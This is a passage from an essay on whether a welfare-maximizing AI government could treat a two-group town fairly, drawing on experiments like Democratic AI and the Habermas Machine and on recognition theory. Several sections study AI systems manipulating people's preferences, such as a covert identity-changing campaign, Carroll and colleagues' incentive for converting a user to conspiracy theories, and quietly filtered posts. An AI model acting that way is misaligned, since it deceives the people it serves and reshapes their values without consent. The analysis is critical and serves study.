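The simplest way for utilitarians to protect B without giving up the calculation is to give B's residents more weight. Rosenfeld and Xu mention affirmative action for a social group as one use of weights. If each of B's residents counts w times, A's emblem alone scores 300 − 200w and B's alone scores 200w − 300. A still wins if w is below 1.5, and B wins if it is above 1.5. The compromise of displaying both emblems always scores 0, so it can at best tie, whatever the weight.

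Other rules would lead the government to show both emblems on the town hall. One, associated with John Rawls, judges each display by how it affects whoever it leaves worst off. Either emblem alone leaves somebody at −5, while both together leave everyone at 0. Another rule counts every loss double, so A's emblem alone scores 300 − 400 = −100, B's alone scores 200 − 600 = −400, and both together score 0. Many people accept these rules for reasons unrelated to emblems. But A's residents would know that a plain sum favours them, and the designers would have to explain to them why they had not used one.

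Rights protect B differently, by limiting the government to maximizing W among policies that violate nobody's rights. *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (Dworkin, 1981) contrasts this approach with an argument about consequences. The "goal-based" argument against censorship is that suppressing pornography would have even worse effects in the long run, while the "rights-based" argument is that censorship is wrong even if the community would be better off with it forever. A right to free speech would let B's residents hang their emblem from their own balconies even if banning it would increase W, but it would not determine what hangs on the town hall. For that they would need a right to equal public display, and A's residents might not agree that one exists.

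The utilitarian can also appeal to long-run effects. Suppose that displaying A's emblem alone carries a one-in-ten chance of unrest that would reduce each of the 100 residents' welfare by 20. The expected loss is 200, so the emblem scores 100 − 200 = −100, and the AI displays both. This may be how a sensible council would think. But if B's residents are peaceful and the chance of unrest is only one in fifty, the expected loss falls to 40, A's emblem scores +60, and the AI displays it alone. B's emblem is then left out because its residents are peaceful. The AI could adopt a policy of never rewarding threats, to avoid encouraging them, but a peaceful minority would still need some other argument for displaying its emblem.

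### The Democratic AI experiment

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether an AI could find a policy that people would vote for. People played an online investment game in groups of four. In each round, players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule called the "referee" divided it among the players. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, which ranged from 2 to 10 coins in different versions of the game.

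The researchers chose three rules for comparison. A strict egalitarian rule divided the fund equally. A libertarian rule gave each player 1.6 times what they had put in. A liberal egalitarian rule paid players according to the share of their coins they had contributed, so a poor player who gave 2 coins out of 2 received as much as a rich one who gave 10 out of 10.

To train the AI, the team first built neural networks that imitated earlier human players. In pilot games, people's votes had depended most on their payout relative to the coins they started with, so the imitation players voted on that basis. The AI adjusted its rule until the rule won as many of their votes as possible. Then 2,508 new people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the three others, and voted on which to use in a final paid round.

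The AI's rule won about 66 percent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 percent against the libertarian one and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian one. When the starting coins were most unequal, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule. In a later test with 244 people, 62 percent preferred it to human players trained as referees and paid £2 for every vote they won. The AI's rule was a version of the liberal egalitarian rule that gave almost nothing back to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins.

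The experiment neither measured nor created group identities among the players. The researchers put strangers together at random, and the only lasting differences between players were their icons and perhaps the size of their coin supply. After voting, players answered seven questions, listed in Koster and colleagues' preprint, on matters such as which referee was fairer, more lenient or better for the majority. None concerned belonging to a group. The players also didn't know which referees were AI-designed, and the team acknowledges that players might have preferred humans if they had known.

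The experiment does show how a minority can fare when an AI seeks votes. The team trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal numbers of coins, this AI paid mainly the three poorer players, who had most of the votes. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. Only 43 percent of the human players voted for this rule over the original AI's. The richer player had some protection because they could withhold coins the majority wanted. B's residents have nothing similar to withhold in a dispute about an emblem, unless they stop cooperating with the town altogether.

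Koster and colleagues warn that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and say that their results do not support "AI government". In their 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues, several of them from the same team, add that training an AI on votes captures "only a limited version of democracy", without deliberation, institutions or leadership. They also point out that much depends on the model of the people being governed. Few real electorates would tolerate the tax policy that the AI Economist devised for its simulated workers, which took more than half of every extra dollar at all income levels, and up to 80 percent of it from people on low incomes.

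### Two teams and a stability score

AI researchers have continued to build systems that search for good social rules. In Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, the subjects were six agents run by language models, in two teams of three. Each team gathered materials for its own building project, and every ten turns the simulation eliminated the agent that had contributed least. An optimizer rewrote the agents' rules again and again to raise a score:

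S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

A society of agents instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, while one under the best evolved rules scored 0.556. Neither society had any conflict, and their survival rates were the same, so the whole improvement came from productivity, which rose from 30 to 91 percent. Under the evolved rules, the agents also nearly stopped communicating, with social actions falling from 62 percent of all actions to under 1 percent.

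These agents had a shared task and no history of humiliation, so we can infer little from their behaviour about how people in A and B would act. But a government could easily copy the score's method of measuring conflict, which is to count aggressive acts. By that measure, two groups who avoid each other completely do as well as two groups who argue and still respect each other, though Mouffe would see only the second case as a democratic achievement.

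Bachmann and colleagues give the public a larger part in setting up such systems. They think different groups of stakeholders may deserve different weights, and that citizens should decide these weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. They also want people to decide beforehand whether a task should involve AI at all. In the town, this would give the residents a better place to have their dispute, but they would still have to agree on how many council seats A and B should get, or whether the council should recognize A and B as groups.

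### The case against preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question the whole project of aligning AI with preferences, which they call preferentism. It assumes, among other things, that an AI serving many people should maximize the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

Harsanyi published a mathematical argument for that assumption in 1955. Suppose that the residents and the AI each have preferences, including over uncertain outcomes, that are consistent enough to represent as a utility function. Suppose also that they all agree on how likely the outcomes are, and that the AI prefers one policy to another whenever all the residents do. Harsanyi proved that the AI must then rank policies by a weighted sum of the residents' utilities. He argued separately for equal weights by imagining someone with an equal chance of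 being any resident. In the original example, this person has a 60 percent chance of belonging to A, so A's emblem is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = +1 to them, and they choose it.

The proof is sound, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people meet its conditions. A rational, well-informed person may be unable to say how many minutes of waiting at the clinic her language is worth, but a utility function has to contain an answer. Comparing her loss with a neighbour's gain requires a further moral judgement, which the mathematics doesn't supply.

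Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that most alignment methods treat preferences as if they never changed and had nothing to do with other people. Some social influences are only practical, as when a person follows a custom because it is convenient. Others help make up what the person values, as when a feminist wants society to uphold equality between men and women. This objection is close to Mouffe's criticism of individualism. An economist can include such concerns by making one person's utility depend on another's, which they accept as a partial solution. But such a formula doesn't distinguish an attachment that a person would endorse on reflection from one that an oppressive community has pressed on her.

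The problem of majorities appears in ordinary AI training too. Companies ask many people to judge whether a model's answers are harmful, and often weight each judgement equally. If most of the judges don't notice a certain kind of insult to a minority, the model will learn to treat it as harmless. In the same way, 60 residents of the town might sincerely report that A's emblem offends nobody. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people the harm would affect, partly because they tend to know more about it.

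Later work has taken up the critique. IEAI (2026), a research brief from an AI ethics institute in Munich, uses the label "preferentist" for current methods of value alignment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels, from passing wishes to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which level an AI should follow. B's residents might want the emblem this year and a peaceful town for their children, and a survey could record either. The paper adds that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI, so a system could also score well by changing what they want.

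Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to align each AI system with standards for its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. They treat preferences as evidence of what people value, not as the goal. They think people will agree on such standards more easily than on a single ranking of all possible outcomes. Where people can't agree, each side can often run its own AI for its own purposes, with little harm to the other.

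That answer suits personal assistants better than town halls. A and B could each have their own assistant, but they share one town hall, and whatever hangs on it affects everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize that disagreement is more dangerous when one side's choice imposes large costs on the other. They also write that if AI is to follow standards we would collectively endorse, "we had better make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them". Mouffe thinks creating that "we" is the task of politics. A and B would have to negotiate a standard for the town hall before they were sure they were one town, though the negotiation might help make them one.

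## Whether an AI government could change the identities it governs

In the examples so far, the town's AI has taken groups A and B as given. But Mouffe holds that political practice helps to form groups, and decisions about schools, holidays and official languages are political practice. A welfare-optimizing AI government therefore cannot treat the residents' preferences as fixed, because what it does this year affects what they will want next year. It might also be able to form milder identities, so that the next generation still speaks two languages but no longer cares much which one comes first on a sign.

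Mouffe can't object to an AI government merely for forming identities, since she wants the left to form a new "we" too. She would have to object to who forms them and how.

### How a score rewards changing what people want

Suppose again that each resident gains or loses 5 over the emblem, but now every year, so that A's emblem alone scores 300 − 200 = 100 each year. The AI is planning for two years, and it could also run a campaign to make B's residents identify with A. In the first year of the campaign, schools and broadcasters drop B's language and history. Each of B's 40 residents loses another 5, so the year scores 300 − 400 = −100. By the second year, the campaign has made B's residents proud of A's emblem. They gain 5 each, so the year scores 300 + 200 = 500.

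| Total welfare with A's emblem up | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Campaign, judged by what residents want each year | −100 | 500 | 400 |
| Campaign, judged by what residents wanted at the start | −100 | 100 | 0 |

An AI that adds up each year's satisfaction will run the campaign, because the total is 400 with the campaign and 200 if people are left alone, but an AI that follows the residents' original wishes will not. The town hall looks the same in every row, so the second year's gain comes entirely from changing the residents.

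Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out the general problem. In simplified notation, a system that tries to satisfy a person at every step maximizes

U = R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + … + R(a_H, θ_H)

Here aₜ is what the system does at step t, and H is the number of steps it plans for. The person's state of mind at that step, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, is θₜ. R is how highly she rates the action in that state of mind. Since the system's actions can change θ, it can raise U either by giving her what she wants or by making her easier to please.

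In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would rate the first showing at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would rate each later one at +100. The system loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every step, so if it plans for more than two steps, its best policy is to convert him. They also prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change a person if the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the original one.

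Planning for a shorter period removes some of these incentives. An AI that planned only one year ahead would not run the campaign in the town, because the first year scores −100. But a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which attracts people now and loses their trust later. An AI government that maximized only next month's satisfaction survey results might stir up group pride just before the survey.

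### Whose preferences should judge the change

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find serious faults in all of them. If a system goes by people's final preferences, it can do anything to them that they will later approve of. If it goes by their initial preferences, it may hold them to wishes they have outgrown. The town might still be acting on B's old grievances after B's residents had forgotten them. Such a system may also change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life if he had it. A system that goes by his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one.

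Their most cautious proposal allows a policy only if the person, in every state of mind she could come to have, would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. The campaign fails this test because B's residents, as they are now, would rather be left alone. But in several of the examples, including Bob's, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

Doing nothing is also harder to define for a government than for a chatbot. The town's schools have to teach in some language, and whether they use A's, B's or both, or teach the groups in separate buildings, the choice will affect how children see themselves. Even asking people what they want isn't neutral, because the context of a decision shapes the preferences people express, as Revel and Pénigaud point out.

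The scores also cannot show which changes are good. Suppose the AI spends the first year on unpopular mixed schools, and in the second year everyone is proud of a new emblem for the whole town. That second year also scores 500. Most people would think this much better than erasing B, but W does not reflect the difference. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers as Bob's.

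In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) trace such problems to a habit of designing AI as if the world would not respond to it. They argue that a system that satisfies people's revealed preferences also shapes those preferences. They also argue, citing Mouffe, that every objective function settles disagreements that a democracy deliberately leaves open.

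They add that people respond to being predicted. If B's residents learned that the AI was trying to soften their attachment to B, they might hold on to it more tightly, making the AI's forecasts wrong. This is a reason to doubt that any ruler, however capable, could shape identities at will. The attempt could still do harm, since an AI that fails to produce the intended identity may produce a different one.

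### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment in using AI to bring political opinions together, which was not meant to change anyone's identity. It tested the Habermas Machine, a system the team built at Google DeepMind. Participants in Britain, usually in groups of five, each wrote a paragraph in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted statements for the whole group, and a second predicted from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts. The machine then held a simulated election, using a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and choose one draft.

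*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), a study of such voting rules, reports that each simulated election had 16 drafts. The participants themselves ranked the winning drafts from four elections. They then criticized the winning statement, again in private, and the machine used their criticisms to write and select a revised version.

This resembles the preference variant of a welfare-optimizing AI government, except that the machine wrote statements rather than making decisions, and it didn't account for how strongly people felt. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team tried social welfare functions in an earlier system, but now warns that these may reward exaggeration, as they could in the town.

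The experiments involved 5,734 people. In each of 75 groups, one randomly chosen participant received some training and was promised a bonus for writing better statements than the machine. The others preferred the machine's statements 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, but the machine's models were small and old by current standards.

The team measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scored 60. After the discussions, the average score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge, so the statements seem to have mattered. But groups also converged in the rounds where they preferred the human's statement, which suggests that the mediation had this effect whoever wrote the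 statement.

Minorities made up 29 percent of a divided group on average. Tessler and colleagues estimated that minority opinions had 29 percent of the influence on the first statement and 36 percent on the revised one. Even so, the majority grew in about 30 percent of rounds, while the minority grew in only 20 to 26 percent.

Most of these groups had little identity at stake. The participants were strangers who never spoke to each other, and nothing depended on what they agreed. The team had also screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments, which might have excluded the dispute over the town hall. The closest test was an online citizens' assembly in which 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, discussed nine questions, including Brexit. Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley showed in *Divided by the Vote* (2021) that many Britons had by then come to identify strongly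 as Leavers or Remainers. Opinions on Brexit did not change, while support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42 to 57 percent, although the evidence for that change was weaker. So opinions on a question about identity can sometimes change, but the team did not measure whether participants felt differently about one another.

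In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the machine gives too much weight to agreement and reduces people's role to writing and rating opinions on their own. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest, in a letter summarized in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood how much depended on its designers' choices.

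Later tests of related systems have had mixed results. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) found that AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than novice human mediators did. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups dividing money between charities felt no more heard with an AI facilitator than without one. Fairness to minorities may also be harder to achieve with more people. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), several models summarized 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and all of them represented minority opinions less well than the rest.

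*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to forming milder identities. American partisans talked to a chatbot that represented one of the parties but defied expectations by disagreeing with its own side or agreeing with the other. According to the paper, this reduced polarization. B's residents might likewise think better of A after talking to a speaker from A who wanted both emblems. But if the AI invented that speaker, it would give them a false impression of their neighbours.

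### Common ground between Israelis and Palestinians

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes online discussions with people whose identities were plainly at stake. More than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Each side first met separately to state its values and its "red lines", the things it would not do and would not accept from the other. One Israeli red line was any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023. This red line worried some of the people planning the next stage, until they agreed that participants could still explain what had caused the attack as long as they didn't claim it was right.

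One way the software scored proposals in the joint discussion was by their support in whichever group liked them least. In the invented town, a statement that all of A and 30 percent of B accepted would score 30, and one that 60 percent of each group accepted would score 60. The larger group therefore can't win just by outnumbering the smaller one, as it can when the AI adds up utilities. A language model turned the most promising proposals into clear statements, and participants voted on the final texts. Every published statement had the support of at least 84 percent of each side. The participants' top-ranked demand was for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages.

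The participants already worked for peace, and there was no comparison group, so the project cannot show how much the AI contributed. It does show that people can find common ground without giving up their identities. Konya and colleagues counted Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third side because they might not fully identify with either of the others, which gave them an equal say as a group. A government that sorts its residents to reconcile them will also make choices like this, and it may strengthen the categories it uses.

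### The objection about organized factions

In *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that much research on AI and democracy leaves out politics by assuming that disinterested individuals reason together for a while, rather than that organized factions compete for power. They think people form their preferences in families, churches, unions and movements, and learn to compromise because they will have to deal with each other again. They admire the Habermas Machine as a new form of representation, but think a temporary group of strangers cannot do what a political party does.

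American doctors, patients and donor families argued for many years over the formula that allocates kidneys for transplant, as David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). Tessler and colleagues regard the time it took as the only serious limitation and hope that AI could make such consultations faster. Farrell and Han, by contrast, think the long argument helped turn people with conflicting interests into a community that could accept a compromise. If they are right, an AI that produced the same formula in an afternoon would have skipped the argument that helped make it acceptable. But the slower process also had a serious drawback, because patients were dying while the argument went on.

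Mediation could work alongside parties. Tessler and colleagues suggest that rival parties could use it to negotiate the wording of a law, and treat the machine's statements as proposals that people can reject. Farrell and Han grant that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition. In the town, parties representing A and B could ask a machine for a draft compromise, argue over it with their own members, and campaign on the result in the next election.

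This reply would be harder to make for a welfare-optimizing AI government, because parties under it could compete only for influence over W. The government might measure opinions better than any party and still remove people's reason to organize, bargain and become attached to something larger than their own group.

### Pressure and nation-building

The campaign in the two-year example succeeded only because the numbers were chosen to make it succeed. In *Backlash* (2020), the political economist Vasiliki Fouka studied a real attempt to suppress part of a group's identity. In 1919, after the First World War, Ohio and Indiana banned German from their elementary schools. Fouka compared German Americans young enough to be affected with slightly older ones, and made the same comparison in neighbouring states without such bans. If the two age groups differed more in Ohio and Indiana than in the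 neighbouring states, the bans probably caused the extra difference.

The children grew up to be more attached to their German identity. They were more likely to marry other German Americans and to give their own children distinctively German names, and less likely to volunteer for the US forces in the Second World War. These effects appeared even though the Supreme Court ruled against such bans in 1923, after only four years. Hostility to Germans during the First World War is unlikely to explain them, because it was widespread in the neighbouring states too. The backlash did not stop assimilation in the long run, since most Americans of German descent now speak only English. But it suggests that the AI's campaign could make group B more determined.

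Other policies have created a shared identity. In *Unity in Diversity?* (2019), Samuel Bazzi, Arya Gaduh and colleagues studied an Indonesian programme that moved about two million people to hundreds of new villages, mostly in the 1980s. The ethnic mix varied between villages, partly by accident. In villages with many small groups, people became more likely to speak the national language at home and marry outside their group, and they gave their children less ethnically distinctive names. Fouka used similar measures, which moved in the opposite direction.

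But in Indonesian villages with a few large groups, ethnic attachment grew stronger. The town, divided 60 to 40, is more like those villages. An AI that simply mixed A and B in the same streets and schools might therefore make the division worse. It might do better to encourage ties that cut across the two groups. However, Indonesia also had a national language that belonged to none of its largest groups, and the town has nothing similar.

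### Persuasion, education and manipulation

After the genocide of 1994, Rwanda's government used radio to promote a single Rwandan identity in place of Hutu and Tutsi. In *Erasing Ethnicity?* (2019), Arthur Blouin and Sharun Mukand compared villages that could receive the broadcasts with villages where hills blocked the signal. They found that people who could receive the broadcasts trusted members of the other group more and paid less attention to ethnicity. A welfare-optimizing AI government would aim for this sort of result. But the policy is still troubling, because people who disagree with the official identity cannot safely argue for another. The state punishes "divisionism", a vague offence that it has used against critics.

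Persuasion is better distinguished from manipulation by asking whether people can see what someone is trying to do to them and refuse than by asking whether the influence gives them reasons or works on their feelings. If Mouffe and Spinoza are right that only a stronger affect can displace an affect, then anyone who changes an identity has to work on feelings, including Martin Luther King. King's listeners knew that he wanted to change their minds. B's residents would not know that the AI wanted to change theirs if it quietly adjusted which neighbours' posts they saw, and the policy might stop working if they found out.

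Education needs a different test because children cannot give informed consent to it. A school that teaches both groups' history and lets pupils question the town's official story also forms identities, but it leaves pupils able to revise them, unlike a school that hides B's history. Pupils' approval as adults can't settle whether the school treated them fairly, since thorough enough indoctrination would produce the same approval.

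A government might pass both tests and still have too much influence. When a party tries to create a new "we", its opponents can offer people a different one. An AI government that ran the schools, selected the news and measured the results would have no such opponent unless somebody protected independent schools, newspapers and parties. Those protections would have to be rights, because if they were only one more item in W, the AI would choose a hidden campaign whenever it expected the campaign to add enough satisfaction.

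## Whether an AI administrator can give recognition

One thing groups ask of a government is recognition, and even a government that left its residents' identities alone would have to respond. Recognizing people means acknowledging that they have a certain standing or identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* distinguishes this from merely classifying them. The town's AI can record that a woman speaks group B's language without affirming anything about her. Recognizing her means seeing something in her that deserves a positive response, and usually accepting an obligation to treat her accordingly.

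Recognition differs from welfare, since a person could be healthy and prosperous in a town that found her language embarrassing. It also goes beyond toleration, because one group might put up with another group's festivals while thinking them worthless. Recognition can confer a legal status, such as citizenship. Respect and esteem are both forms of recognition. People owe respect equally to everyone who can make choices and answer for them, whereas they esteem someone for particular qualities or achievements.

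The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor did much to bring the term into political theory. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) he called recognition a "vital human need", because people form their sense of who they are partly from how others see them. He distinguished a politics of equal dignity, which gives everyone the same rights, from a politics of difference, which asks others to acknowledge what is distinctive about a group. Under a politics of equal dignity, B's residents get the same clinic as everyone else, but their claim about the town hall belongs to the politics of difference.

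In *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), the German philosopher Axel Honneth argued that love gives people self-confidence, legal rights give them self-respect, and esteem for their contributions gives them self-esteem. He thinks that people denied love, rights or esteem feel wronged, and that this feeling drives much social conflict.

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser worried that demands for recognition were crowding out demands for a fairer distribution of wealth. In her examples, gay people suffer mainly from a culture that humiliates them and workers mainly from economic exploitation, though most disadvantaged groups suffer from both. She wants institutions that let everyone take part in social life as equals. Honneth replied that disputes about distribution are themselves about recognition, since people take low pay as a sign that society places little value on their work.

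Fraser's version of recognition looks easier for an AI to give, because it requires changing institutions rather than anyone's feelings. The town's AI could immediately translate every form into B's language. But no resident has a say in choosing policies under a welfare-optimizing AI government, so A and B would be political equals only in that neither had any power.

Taylor and Honneth describe a claim that other people could in principle satisfy. Mouffe instead asks how people come to identify with a group, and she expects conflict to continue after any particular demand has been met. In her account, adversaries respect each other's right to fight for their ideas but need not esteem those ideas. British women's campaign for the vote fits both views. Women won the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, and hardly anyone has disputed it since, so that claim was satisfied. Feminists went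 on to fight about pay, abortion and much else.

### The argument that an optimizer cannot recognize anyone

Andrew Sorota, who works on AI and democracy, thinks people want the social order to acknowledge that their voice counts, an idea he traces through Francis Fukuyama to Hegel. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, he argues that an AI system can neither respect nor disrespect anyone because "it simply optimizes". He thinks that having the system explain its decisions would not help, because it would still be imposing them.

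Any one of three reasons would be enough to support his conclusion. Recognition may be worth having only from someone whose judgement one values. It may have to respond to who people are, and fail if someone gives it in order to satisfy them. Or B's residents may want it from A's residents, in which case no administrator can supply it.

In Hegel's story of the master and the slave, two people fight for recognition until one submits. The winner gets little from the loser's acknowledgement, because he does not regard a slave as a free and competent judge. An AI that had to praise B's culture whenever praise raised W would be in a position similar to the slave's, and B's residents would learn nothing about their culture from its praise.

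People value some verdicts from machines. A chess player may be prouder when an engine rates her move as the best available than when her friends admire it, because the engine is the better judge. No comparable standard exists for judging a language or an emblem. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry adds that esteem given without accurate knowledge, or against the giver's own convictions, may be a further insult. An AI that had read everything written in B's language would know more about it than most of A's residents do, but it is much less clear that the AI would have convictions for its praise to express.

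Respect depends less than esteem does on who gives it. If a clerk turns a woman away from a polling station because of her accent, he wrongs her even if she thinks he is a fool. She wants to vote and does not care about his good opinion. Hegel's point is therefore a stronger objection to an AI that hands out esteem than to one that upholds rights.

### Recognition as a by-product

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described states that are "essentially by-products", which people can reach only while aiming at something else. People who try hard to fall asleep stay awake, those who try to be spontaneous fail, and those who try to impress others often fail once the others notice. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster applied the idea to politics. He argued that citizens may gain self-respect by taking part, but only if they are trying to decide something that matters. A debate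 staged to improve their characters would not have this effect.

Recognition looks like a state of this kind. Suppose the town's AI puts up B's emblem because it predicts that B's residents will then report higher satisfaction. They wanted the town to acknowledge that they belong there, but the AI put up the emblem to keep them content. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) used the term "objective attitude" for seeing a person as someone to manage or treat rather than as someone to argue with or resent. An AI that maximizes W takes this attitude to everybody, and if it is a transparent government that publishes W, everybody knows that it does.

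The argument proves less than it seems to. Many of Elster's examples are states that people can't deliberately bring about in themselves, but other people can sometimes do it for them. Nobody can surprise herself on purpose, for example, but her friends can throw her a surprise party. People who grant recognition also usually have other aims. Politicians make a language official partly to win votes or prevent a rebellion, and its speakers still celebrate. If every ulterior motive spoiled recognition, hardly any government would have given it.

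It seems to matter more whether the acknowledgement still binds the giver when it becomes inconvenient. Under Finnish law, a municipality is bilingual if at least 3,000 of its residents, or at least 8 percent of them, speak its minority language, Finnish or Swedish. The government reviews the list of bilingual municipalities every ten years using official statistics. A computer could easily apply this rule, and group B, with 40 percent, would qualify. Swedish speakers get services in their language whether or not this raises anyone's satisfaction score. Under a welfare-optimizing AI government, a similar rule would give B this security only if it worked as a right that limited which policies the AI could choose.

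### Recognition from the other group

B's residents may care more about what their neighbours think of them than about the AI's motives. If A's residents walk past both emblems every day and still think of B's residents as guests, the display has not given them the recognition they wanted.

Yet people often want recognition from the state in particular. Many same-sex couples who campaigned for the right to marry already had their friends' approval and had no hope of winning over their opponents. They wanted the law to treat their relationships as equal to others. Laws can have this meaning because legislators pass them in the name of all citizens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, philosophers broadly agree that institutions express the attitudes of the people who design or maintain them. If A's residents vote for a rule that guarantees both emblems, the display carries their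 acknowledgement even if software applies the rule. If the AI chooses both emblems by itself, it is hard to say whose acknowledgement the display carries, except perhaps the designers'.

The same reasoning shows how an AI government could insult people, which Sorota's argument seems to rule out. He himself mentions the Dutch welfare scandal, in which automated systems led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. Although the software felt no contempt, the tax authority had used nationality in assessing the risk of fraud, and families with foreign roots could reasonably take this as the state's opinion of them. If a state can deny people recognition through software, it should also be able to give it that way. This may be harder, though, because honouring people, unlike insulting them, rarely happens by accident.

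### Power-sharing in Northern Ireland

Constitutions and courts already give groups formal standing through official languages, regional autonomy and guaranteed seats, and the officials who administer these arrangements need not feel anything about the people concerned. In Northern Ireland, for example, the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely ended three decades of violence between nationalists, who want a united Ireland, and unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom. It recognizes everyone's right to identify as Irish, British or both.

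Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly register as nationalist, unionist or other, and some important decisions need support from both main groups. One test requires support from 60 percent of the members who vote, including at least 40 percent of the nationalists and 40 percent of the unionists. A First Minister and a deputy First Minister, normally one from each side, hold equal powers. Most of the other ministries go to parties by a formula. It divides each party's seats by one plus the number of ministries the party already has, and the party with the highest result chooses next.

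An AI could do this arithmetic perfectly. Suppose the invented town adopted the same voting test for a council of six members from A and four from B. If A's six councillors vote for their own emblem alone and B's four vote against it, the proposal has 60 percent support overall but none from B, so it fails. If three of A's councillors and all four of B's vote for both emblems, the proposal has the support of 70 percent of the council, 50 percent of A's councillors and all of B's, so it passes. In the earlier calculation, A's emblem alone won by 100 units of welfare. Under this rule, A would have to ask B for support however large that margin was. The need for A to ask is a large part of what gives B standing, and that need disappears if the AI chooses the display itself.

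The dispute over the Irish language in Northern Ireland shows that people's reaction to a decision can depend on who makes it. In December 2016 a unionist minister cut a scheme worth about £50,000 that helped people attend Irish classes. He restored the money within weeks, but many nationalists had taken the cut as contempt. Their anger added to a larger scandal over energy subsidies that brought the government down in January 2017. An AI that made the same cut to balance a budget might have caused less offence, because fewer people would have suspected it of despising Irish.

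Civil servants then ran the departments without ministers for three years. They kept hospitals and schools open, but they had no authority to decide whether Irish should have official status. The UK Parliament gave it that status in 2022. This is evidence that a third party can give a group recognition, since the Assembly did not pass the law itself. However, the law followed a 2020 deal under which the main nationalist and unionist parties had returned to government together.

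Power-sharing also has drawbacks that would count against it in a welfare calculation. The largest party on either side can stop the government by walking out, and the Assembly did not function for more than nine years in total between 2002 and 2024. The system also gives less standing to people who belong to neither side. The Alliance Party, whose members register as "other", won 17 of the 90 seats in 2022, but its votes do not count toward the 40 percent required from each side. In 2001 three Alliance members temporarily registered as unionists so that the Assembly could elect a First Minister. A resident of the town who has one parent from each group would have a similar complaint, whether a council or an AI applied the rule.

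An apology is harder to automate than a voting rule. In 2010 Prime Minister David Cameron apologized in Parliament for Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot unarmed civilians in Derry in 1972, and a crowd outside the city's Guildhall cheered. Cameron was five when the killings happened, but his apology counted because he could speak for the state that had employed the soldiers. An AI might have established the facts faster than the official inquiry, which took twelve years, and it could have written the same words. But it could have apologized for the state only if people accepted that it represented the state. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that good performance does not guarantee this acceptance.

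### What fair treatment tells people

It is easier to test what makes people feel that an authority has treated them fairly, and psychologists have studied this. An older theory held that people want a say in decisions because it helps them get the result they want. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people also treat an authority's behaviour as information about their own standing in the group it represents. An official who listens to them, is polite and applies the same rules to everyone shows them that they are valued members, while one who ignores them shows the opposite, even if he decides in their favour.

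In an experiment that Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990, students received a target for a piece of work. Some could comment only after the experimenter had set the target, when it was too late to change it. They still thought the procedure fairer than did students who could not comment at all. Students who could comment beforehand thought it fairer still, so people care about influence as well as standing.

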